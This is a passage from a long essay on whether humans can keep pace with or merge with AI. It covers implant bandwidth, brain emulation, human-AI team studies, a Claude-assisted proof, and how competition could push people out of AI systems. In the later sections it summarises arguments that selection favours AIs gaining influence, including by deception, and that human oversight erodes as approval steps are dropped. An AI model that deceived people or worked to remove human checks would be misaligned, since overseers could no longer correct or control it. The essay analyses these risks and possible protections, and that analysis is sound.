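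According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, the company presents the agent as a first illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. I think it better illustrates how much a slow link allows. A 20-word request contains about 100 bits of information, and the agent might then work for hours. Someone who typed the same request would get the same result. Being able to make that request is a great gain for a man who can't type or speak, but he still has the same kind of relationship to Grok as any other user.

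### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reports in *Think Fast* that its device reaches over 200 bits per second. That is more than 20 times the first results from systems like Neuralink's, but the two companies are measuring different things.

The Paradromics test used sheep. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (2025), Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues played the animals rapid sequences of pure tones while recording from the auditory cortex, which responds to sound. A neural network then tried to identify each tone from the activity on 421 channels. The information transfer rate averaged 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in the other, with the best results from tones of about 10 milliseconds. If such tones are played without gaps, there are 100 per second, so 200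 bits per second is 2 bits per tone, enough to identify which of four equally likely tones was playing.

The preprint *SONIC* treats the brain and the implant together as a noisy communication channel. The experimenters send in a known signal and calculate how much of it comes out at the other end, which measures how much information the hardware can carry. Neuralink's figure measures how fast a person can make choices and send them through the hardware. Paradromics also produced a demonstration in which text streams from a sheep's brain at the speed of a skilled reader, but the experimenters had chosen the text and turned each letter into five tones, which the sheep only had to hear.

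Paradromics discloses its method and says such benchmarks don't replace testing with users. The result does help Musk's case in one respect. If an implant can already extract 200 bits per second from a sheep, hardware may soon stop being the limit for human users, and the question would then be how much information they have available to send.

### Is the body the bottleneck?

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so for typing they count which key is pressed but not how hard. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

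To test whether slow fingers limit the rate, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking one in means absorbing about 65 bits. In one world-record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. Solving it took roughly as long as studying it, which suggests that slow hands were not the limit, since studying should then have been much quicker.

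The table compares some of their figures with those for implants. The rates for Neuralink's speech trial use the same conversion as the typist's rate.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Speaking through an implant at 75 words a minute | 6 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Neuralink's record for cursor control | 11 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
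| Neuralink's target of 140 spoken words a minute | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Tones decoded from a sheep's brain | 202–230 |

On this scale, Neuralink's target would let a person who can't speak communicate at the speed of a fast typist. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. They call the feeling of having far more to express than one can say "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which makes it feel as though they were having all of them at once.

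The estimate also weakens the second premise. The cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, vastly more than a person puts out, but people use very little of that information. A reader takes in only about three or four times as much as a typist puts out, and closing this smaller gap would not make anyone a match for a machine.

Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Another way of counting puts ordinary speech at 39 bits per second, three times what Zheng and Meister get for an English narrator. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in the New York Times (Zimmer 2024), notes that the rate would also be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He nevertheless found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for keeping up with AI. Even 50 bits per second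 would be a tiny fraction of the million that Musk predicted.

A more serious gap is that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026) observes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that there could still be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that no ordinary task reveals. Jiang, a biomedical engineer, doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution, yet their rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because they always had to match the timing of muscles. Thinking a thousand times faster than the body could act would then have been of little use.

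Implants could test whether the body limits how fast people can make deliberate choices in a task. If someone using an implant could make them at 100 bits per second where others manage 10, the body was a limit. The record of 11.32 bits per second doesn't settle the question, because today's decoders and electrodes may still be limiting users' speed.

### What a better link could still do

Matt Angle runs Paradromics and has a commercial interest in faster implants, but he accepts much of this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he says that if the estimate is right, our thinking may be the part of us most in need of replacement. He defends high data rates mostly on other grounds. One is that a device has to record a lot of data to extract a little, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number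 plate. Another is that people care about experience as well as results. A blind person might get all the useful facts about a scene from a spoken description and still want to see it.

Both points are sound, and they justify building better implants for patients. Neither gives a healthy person a way to keep up with AI.

Jiang identifies a further limit on what an implant can usefully send. As an implant records more neurons, it picks up words that a person considered and rejected, actions they were about to take and then cancelled, and feelings they would rather keep private. None of this counts as communication until the person chooses or at least approves it, and approving takes time. Neuralink's engineers met a version of this problem at the home of the man with ALS, where they built a detector for when he intends to speak, so that he no longer had to press a button. An AI that skipped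 the approval and acted directly on the raw signals might be faster, but the person would no longer be deciding what it did.

Writing to the brain might achieve more than reading from it. Learning is slow, and a link that put knowledge straight into memory could save years. Zheng and Meister estimate that a textbook of 500,000 characters contains about 500,000 bits, so absorbing it at 10 bits per second takes 14 hours. Jiang argues that physical skills would be hard to transfer even with perfect stimulation. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands and the feel of her muscles, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts would be easier to transfer.

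Brain implants are far worse at writing information into the brain than at reading it. Stimulating the cortex can give a person a sense of touch from a robot arm, which makes the arm easier to control. Restoring vision has proved much harder. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on implants in the eye, all the patients who received them remain legally blind. Neuralink hopes to stimulate the visual cortex instead, and expects the first images to look like early Atari graphics. Writing knowledge into the brain, such as a chapter of organic chemistry, is much further off.

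The most ambitious reply to Zheng and Meister is that an AI should join in while a thought is still forming, as one part of the brain does with another, instead of communicating with a finished thought. The two halves of the brain share about 200 million nerve fibres, and no one experiences one half as dictating to the other. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If each fibre carries that much, the halves exchange about 2 billion bits per second, though the whole person still acts at about 10 bits per second.

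This is probably the best case for a real merger. The limit of ten bits per second applies to what the whole person does, not to how much the parts of the brain exchange. An AI connected in this way might make a person's thoughts better without making them faster. But it would need something like the connection between the two halves of the brain, and Neuralink's implant has only about 1,000 electrodes, with 3,000 planned. The two halves also grow up together and learn to use each other's signals from the start. Vinge's proposal to raise animal embryos with an electronic grid in their brains would give a machine the same opportunity. An adult brain would have to learn to use the machine's signals late in life, and no one knows how well it could. Even if the connection worked, the human part might not go on contributing anything useful.

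### Newer companies

Altman now has his own company in this field, Merge Labs. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported that it was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. In January 2026 the company announced $252 million in funding. It aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, so that nothing has to go into the brain tissue. If that worked, healthy people might be much more willing to use it. Investors have shown confidence in this aim, but it is well beyond what ultrasound can do today.

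Fortune reported in September 2026 that Kurzweil had moved to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to read and stimulate neurons with nanoparticles that enter the brain through the nose. This is close to the method he has long predicted, but his involvement is not evidence that the particles will work.

Conduit, another start-up, comes closest to testing whether a thought can be decoded before it becomes words. It records brain activity with headsets and trains models to predict what a person is about to say or type. The company says it has collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people. The dataset is unusually large, but its size doesn't show how well the models can decode thoughts, and a headset picks up a blurred mixture of signals through the skull.

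### Copying a brain

Emulation would replace the biological brain with a simulation. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient, but researchers today start with a dead, chemically preserved brain. First they scan it, usually by cutting it into slices far thinner than a hair and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Next, software reconstructs the wiring by tracing each neuron from image to image and marking the synapses, where neurons connect, and people correct the mistakes. Finally, researchers turn the map into a simulation by giving each neuron a rule for when to fire and each synapse a strength.

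A map of the brain's wiring shows which neurons connect and gives some idea of how strongly, but it doesn't show everything about how they behave. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, therefore treats recording the activity of living neurons as a separate task, alongside mapping the wiring and simulating the brain and body. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is hard to explain from its wiring. Biologists published that wiring in 1986, but decades later researchers were still trying to explain how it produces the worm's behaviour.

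The most impressive results have come from fruit flies. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule of adding up its incoming signals and firing when they pass a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, so wiring by itself can reveal a surprising amount about how a brain works.

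In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this type to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model helped select the behaviour, while separate software controlled the detailed leg movements. The model's synapses have fixed strengths, so the simulated fly can't learn. It also doesn't preserve what one particular fly had learned, and a person would want an upload to preserve what they had learned.

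Work on mice has covered either a small piece of the brain in great detail or a large area in much less. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity. Later that year another team simulated a whole mouse cortex, about 10 million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They generated the connections from general data about mice, so the simulation represents a typical cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

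A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Even at a dollar per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. Researchers at Harvard and Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they imaged a single cubic millimetre of human cortex. A whole brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at that rate its data would fill about 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives.

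The finished description could be far smaller. Zheng and Meister calculate that about 50 terabytes could record the strength of all 100 trillion synapses. Simulating a brain also looks easier than scanning one. If neurons fire about three times a second, a simulation has to process some 300 trillion signals a second, and the largest supercomputers perform more than a billion billion operations a second. These figures assume that simplified models of neurons are good enough. If memory or character also depends on the chemistry inside each cell, both the scan and the simulation become much harder, and no one yet knows how much of that detail matters.

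If brain emulation ever works, it could speed up thought itself, which no implant can do. A person whose simulated brain ran 100 times faster than the original would make choices at about 1,000 bits per second and could do a year's thinking in less than four days. It is unclear whether that would be the same person. The emulation would also begin with ordinary human abilities, and anyone with a computer that fast could use it to run an AI instead.

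## Would competition leave a human part in a merged system?

Even if people could merge with AI, the human part might not last. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of a merged mind to dominate, and a rival could save money by leaving out a biological part that contributed nothing. Under competition, the human part would therefore survive only if it added more value than it cost to keep, or if rules or people's preferences protected it. So far, people have tended to improve a joint system when they were better than the AI at the task, and to make it worse when they weren't.

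Keeping a person in the system means paying them, waiting for them and accepting that they will spoil some good decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. A person checks them all, corrects 30 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions. The person fixes 30 decisions and spoils 18, a net gain of 12. Now suppose the AI improves until it gets 990 right, while the person checks as well as before. They fix 3 decisions and spoil about 20, so the system would do better without them.

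In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, and the person catches a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct decisions, checking helps only if

c × (1 − p) > s × p

With the figures above, the person stops helping once the AI is right about 94 per cent of the time, even if they work for free. This can happen as the AI improves, without the person getting any worse at their job. They may still be worth having if the mistakes they catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

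### Chess teams

Computer chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Internet Chess Club (2025), Kasparov then proposed "Advanced Chess", in which each player consults a computer, and played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. The idea was that a person guiding a computer would be stronger than either alone.

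For some years, combining people with computers seemed to work. In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of the two. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398, while a grandmaster needs about 2500. A player 800 points behind can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, so the amateurs can't have won by knowing more about chess. Kasparov attributed the result to a better process for working with the machines.

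The advantage of human-computer teams didn't last. *AI in Chess* (2026) dates their era from 1998 to about 2014, and puts the present gap between people and the best chess programs at 820 rating points, about as far as Cramton was behind a grandmaster. Someone who overrules a program today will usually make the move worse, as an amateur would by correcting a grandmaster.

In chess, people remained useful to computers for about 17 years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. They could help by noticing some of a computer's weaknesses or choosing well between several computers, even if they played worse than the computers did. This contribution disappeared when the programs had too few weaknesses left for people to find. Chess is an unusually easy case for machines, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In most work, somebody also has to decide what the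 system should try to achieve.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

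When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Two of the tasks show this clearly because the experimenters used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
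| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Malone's explanation, in an MIT Sloan article, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The participants in both tasks came from the same pool, so the people identifying birds were not specialists, but they were better than the AI at that task and could apparently tell which of its answers to reject. The people reading hotel reviews couldn't, and they rejected too many correct answers.

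In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI offered a suggestion and a person made the final decision, so the results mostly concern that arrangement. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better. The combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. On creative tasks, they beat the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but there were only 34 comparisons, so the gain could be due to chance.

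Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, and had AI agents find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI working together beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. That loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the other 91 per cent can show that AI helps people but not whether the AI would have done as well without them.

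In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of the experiments might explain the difference. Dividing the work this way also means that people keep only the parts they do better than AI, and there may be fewer of those each year.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data. A typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and never found out which answers were right, so nobody could learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included participants who got this feedback. With it, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with a loss of 0.17 without feedback. When participants also got an explanation of the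 AI's reasoning, the gain was 0.30. However, none of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, and the gains were small enough that they might be zero.

It's very plausible that practice helps, but what people learn depends on how good the AI is. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually came to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had enough information to see that it was better. If the AI is better at nearly everything, a well-trained person will agree with it nearly every time, and so will stop making its decisions worse but won't improve them.

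### A proof with a human guide

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and it was the most famous open question in mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians certified the proof the next day. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

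*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes one step of the claimed proof. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The mathematician, Alpöge, found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Claude suggested a length of √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million.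 Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, which suggests that guidance still added a great deal. Claude's earlier attempt to resolve the hypothesis, which Anthropic described in August, offers some support for this. Claude didn't succeed, but it reached a different new result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Comparing the two attempts isn't a fair test, since the model may have improved in the meantime. Giving the November model the same problem without Alpöge would show how much the guidance contributed, but nobody has reported doing this.

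In this case, the human role in execution is clearer. Once Alpöge had set the direction, a leading specialist could no longer keep up with the work, let alone speed it up. Checking has also largely passed to machines. When Hsu used AI in physics, experts had to look for its mistakes, but Lean can check a proof that no person has read. People mainly had to make sure that the statement being proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and they had software to help with that too. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof.

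Guidance may therefore be the last thing people contribute to such a team, as it was in chess. Guiding AI would not employ many people, because one guide was enough here and few mathematicians could have taken Alpöge's place. AI can also learn to provide guidance, and the central idea of Hsu's physics paper already came from a model. However, mathematics suits AI particularly well, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the same models will continue to struggle to plan a wedding.

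People can guide an AI by choosing its goals or its methods. If the AI becomes better at choosing methods, a person who insists on choosing them slows the work down. But a couple using an AI to plan their wedding still have to say what kind of wedding they want. They keep that role because the wedding is for them, and they would lose it only if the system stopped working on people's behalf.

### Could humans and AI become one organism?

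Every animal and plant cell descends from a lasting union of two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the other to the mitochondria, which supply energy. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* in 2025 whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual" in a similar way. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions. In the union they imagine, AI coordinates information while humans supply energy and reproduction.

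Dependence alone wouldn't make humans and AI one individual in this sense. Human-AI pairs would also have to differ from one another, leave offspring that resembled them, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. Natural selection could then act on the pair as a unit. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) showed that a society could easily bring this about by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copying the algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. Because children already inherit their parents' genes, they would then inherit both parts of the pair.

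Rainey's paper also describes an experiment that bears on whether the weaker partner survives. Researchers put two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and one green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the communities in half of the wells and used samples from the others to start new ones. When they chose which communities to keep at random, the faster-growing green cells had completely taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mix of colours, the red cells also survived.

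The red cells survived because the researchers threw away the communities that were losing them, not because the cells became more competitive within their wells. Humans in a union with faster-growing AI might need the same protection, but they have no outside researcher to provide it. Rainey expects that a partnership that lasted long enough would eventually hold together by itself, since selection would favour partners that depended on each other. However, the people in it might not be in charge.

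In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey considers three ways such a union might begin. AI systems that persist without reproducing might change which people have children. AI systems that reproduce might form partnerships with people, as separate species do. Or children might inherit AI from their parents as part of their development. Only the last two would create pairs that evolve as units. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, but warns that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that starts a union will end up controlling it. Humans could become essential but subordinate, as happened to the ancestor of mitochondria, which lost most of its genes to the nucleus.

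Hochberg is less worried, arguing that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still produced more complex and stable forms. That is true of the whole organism, but people considering a merger will mostly care about what happens to the human part. Mitochondria have lasted because cells need the work they do. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described a single-celled gut organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that did the one job for which they still needed mitochondria. AI has even less reason to rely on people for energy, since power stations already supply it, and robots might one day take over the physical work people do.

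Even a stable union might not be the kind of merger that matters to Musk or Altman. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual from a cognitive one. Humans and AIs might have linked fates for generations without becoming a single mind.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, makes the most optimistic case for symbiosis. The Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (2025) introduces his view that cooperation matters as much in evolution as competition, and that species don't usually form a ladder with one at the top. On this view, asking whether AI will replace people is like asking whether the nucleus replaced the mitochondria. He holds that larger intelligences form when smaller ones combine, and that humanity is already part of such a combination.

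His group ran its own experiment, filling a computer with 8,192 short strings of random symbols, a few of which happened to be instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated them. After about six million rounds, programs that could copy themselves suddenly appeared and spread. Agüera y Arcas argues that complex programs like these arise when simpler copiers join together. But he explains that a program that stops copying gets overwritten by one that still can. Cooperation in the experiment doesn't protect a part that has stopped contributing, so the experiment supports the condition for human survival.

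Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on AI and ethics, objects to using biological metaphors for systems that people engineer. In a post titled *Engineering and Responsibility*, she argues that engineers are responsible for their products in a way that nobody is responsible for evolution. She would apply this even to the effect of AI on human genes, since people can see what they are doing. Bryson is right that "co-evolution" can make a company's decision sound like a law of nature. Rainey's example supports Bryson's case, since a government would have to pass a law requiring everyone to carry the devices. But competition can also select among things that people design. Engineers plan every detail of an airliner, and manufacturers still go bankrupt if airlines prefer a rival's. So the objection shows that people could prevent a bad outcome, but not that they will.

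### How competition could push people out

Nick Bostrom described how a merged mind might lose its human part in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined uploaded people who could buy modules for particular mental tasks. If a module did arithmetic or planning better than their own minds, they would use it, and those who refused would earn less. They might eventually replace every function, including the ones that made them conscious. Each purchase would look sensible, but the result could be a very productive economy with no conscious beings left in it.

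The same thing could happen without uploading. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet the conditions for selection, because they vary, developers keep the features of successful versions, and successful versions spread. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace people and gain influence, including by deception. However, customers and developers do much of the selecting at present, and they mostly want helpful AI, just as cattle breeders wanted docile animals. The argument becomes much stronger if people stop paying attention to what they are selecting.

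Suppose, for example, that a company uses AI to make offers to its customers. The AI needs 5 minutes to prepare an offer, and a manager takes another 55 to read and approve it.

1. At first the AI makes serious mistakes, and the manager is well worth the delay.
2. The AI improves. The manager now approves almost everything, and some of the few changes they make are wrong.
3. A competitor stops requiring approval for small orders. It replies in 5 minutes instead of an hour and wins customers.
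4. The first company does the same, even though its managers would rather not. They raise the limit for unapproved orders each time they lose business.
5. Companies that insist on approval shrink or close, so most of those left don't require it.
6. After some years, few people have any practice in judging offers. Bringing back approval would now cost more than keeping it would have done.

The manager becomes a greater disadvantage as the AI gets faster. At first, a company that doesn't need the manager's approval replies 12 times as quickly as one that does. If the AI speeds up tenfold, the company without approval replies in 30 seconds, while the one with the manager still takes 55 and a half minutes, or 111 times as long. A brain implant wouldn't save much of that time, because the manager would still have to think.

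Companies already compete, and Rainey adds that AI could also let them have offspring, which they normally don't. If an AI system stored a successful company's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy the system into new companies, which would then hire people to work with it. Those companies would probably choose and keep employees who complied with the AI's decisions. Competition would therefore leave people in these companies, but would select them for not interfering with the AI.

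Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over most of this work, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves. The losses would also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power would have less influence over the law, and so would find it harder to protect the economic power they still had. This could happen without any AI rebelling or anyone deciding that humans should lose control.

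### What could protect people

The law can remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people involved. If every company must have a manager approve its offers, none of them loses customers to a rival for doing so. Companies may still treat approval as a formality and have someone sign hundreds of offers an hour without reading them. A law that protects real judgement would have to limit how much one person may approve. That limit would make the cost of human approval visible and give companies a reason to lobby against the law. Companies in countries without the law would also keep their advantage.

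Ownership offers a different kind of protection, because shareholders can live on a company's profits without contributing any work. Butler compared people under machines to horses under people, but horses never owned the farms they worked on, whereas people can own AI systems. Those who did could remain rich after competition had removed every human worker. Most people own few shares, however, so this would protect only a minority unless governments spread ownership or taxed the profits. It also depends on courts and police to enforce property rights. Even then, owners who can't understand what their companies are doing may control them only in a legal sense.

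People may also prefer human involvement for its own sake. Chess.com, for example, has about 250 million users even though a computer can beat all of them. Mathematicians feel something similar about proofs. Maynard was delighted that someone had solved the Riemann hypothesis but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. They want to understand mathematics as well as know which statements are true, and an AI can't do their understanding for them. This kind of demand could give many people work and status, but it wouldn't give them much power, because status like a world chess champion's doesn't bring control of a company or an army.

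Coordination is the most complete solution and the hardest to achieve. Competition eliminates human managers only if some company is free to operate without them. If all the countries and companies that matter agreed to keep people in certain decisions, and could detect cheating, companies would no longer go out of business for being slower. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making authority, could reliably prevent evolution from taking a direction nobody wanted. A singleton would be a drastic remedy, because a bad one would have no rivals to correct it. Narrower agreements might be enough for the most important decisions, such as the use of weapons or control over the training of new AI systems.

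Any such agreement would be easier to reach early. Companies and governments still need people to build chips, run power stations and fight wars, so people can bargain for a protected role. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have less to bargain with each time a machine takes over one of those jobs.

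## Would settling space end the contest or decide it?

People who can't compete with AI on Earth might hope to settle in space. Some writers think space has room for every kind of successor, so it won't matter who is ahead. Others expect machines to dominate there because they don't need air or food. Pessimists fear that people who settle different worlds will become strangers and then enemies. Highly capable AI will probably exist long before anyone can raise a family on Mars, and the journey will be much easier for machines, which is a problem for the view that being ahead won't matter.

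### Room for everyone

The idea that space could keep rivals apart goes back at least to 1929. Bernal guessed then that about a tenth of the world's people, mostly scientists and technicians, might want to change their bodies radically. He worried that one planet might not have room for both groups, and that the altered people would reduce the unaltered population until it was no longer a nuisance. He suggested sending the altered people into space, which would avoid this.

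Dividing the territory this way would still leave one side in power. Bernal suggested that the Earth might become a "human zoo", run so cleverly that its inhabitants wouldn't know anyone was studying them. They would survive as a species but lose control of their future. Bernal also thought the split might never happen, because science has to recruit talented people from the whole population and most scientists feel loyal to humanity. But he expected these ties to weaken as scientific institutions grew richer and more independent.

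The word "cyborg" comes from a plan to adapt the body to space. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. They estimated that an astronaut uses about 10 pounds of food, fluid and oxygen a day, or more than 1.6 tonnes a year. They proposed cooling the body to reduce these needs and replacing breathing with a device that recovers oxygen from carbon dioxide. Implanted pumps would release drugs automatically when sensors detected radiation or a change in blood pressure. Simple pumps of this kind already worked in rats at the time, but astronauts still live in sealed cabins full of ordinary air. The changes wouldn't be heritable, so every generation would need its own operations.

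The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that surviving away from Earth was more a problem of biology than of engineering, and he wanted to adapt plants and animals as well as people. In *Innumerable as the Starrs of Night* (1972), he imagined giant trees growing on comets, with people living among them. In *Freeze-dried Fish and Warm-blooded Plants* (1997), he proposed plants that would grow airtight greenhouses around themselves and join up, like coral, to make homes for people.

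Dyson also believed that genetic engineering would inevitably divide humanity into several species. According to Foresight Institute's *Freeman Dyson on New Species of Humans*, he thought it would be a disaster to let this happen without restraint. He wanted people to spread out because "one planet is not enough" for all the kinds of mind and body they might create. In a passage that McNeil posted to an early internet forum, Dyson predicted "conflicts and tragedies" among a million species, but he thought the sane would do better in the long run.

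Settling space would help only those who left, and few people could. One of the launchers Dyson described, a giant laser, would send up half a million two-person spacecraft a year. They would carry a million people, while the world's population grows by about 70 million a year. *Pale blue dot or bust* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2023) cites an estimate that moving 9 billion people off the planet would take more than 80 times the energy the world used in 2010. Nearly everyone would therefore stay on Earth, and settling space would end their contest with AI only if the AI left.

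### Why machines may suit space better

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, in *The Future of Spaceflight*, a speech from 2024, argued that a few settlers on Mars will begin the posthuman era. He has made the argument many times, and its steps are roughly these:

1. By 2100 some privately funded adventurers may be living on Mars, under a dome or in a cave.
2. Their bodies suit Mars badly, so they have a much stronger motive than people on Earth to redesign themselves and their children.
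3. Regulators on Earth can't reach them, so they are free to use whatever genetic and electronic methods exist.
4. They become a different species within a few hundred years.
5. Flesh-and-blood brains can grow only so large and so powerful, but computers don't have the same limits, so the settlers' descendants may become electronic.
6. Electronic beings need no atmosphere, may prefer weightlessness and could live almost for ever, so they leave Mars for deep space and other stars.

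In this sequence, human enhancement and AI form one line of descent, from enhanced people to machines, so whoever ends up with the power is an heir to the human lineage. Bernal had expected something similar. He thought space would favour "mechanized" people over organic ones, and that containing no living material at all would become more and more of an advantage.

The settlers would have a motive to change their bodies. Gizmodo's *A Bioengineered Future in Deep Space* reprints Dyson's hope that people with tougher skin might one day walk bare-faced in the winds of Mars. But Clynes and Kline noted that blood at body temperature starts to boil when the pressure around it falls below about 60 millimetres of mercury, and the pressure on Mars is about 5. Living outdoors there would take far more than new skin, which makes an electronic body look more attractive.

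Settlers may not be free to change themselves. A small base would depend on Earth for medicines, computer chips and spare parts, so governments could threaten to cut off supplies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes governments responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space. To ignore such threats, a colony would have to be much larger than a band of adventurers. A small group would also have few children in whom to test genetic changes.

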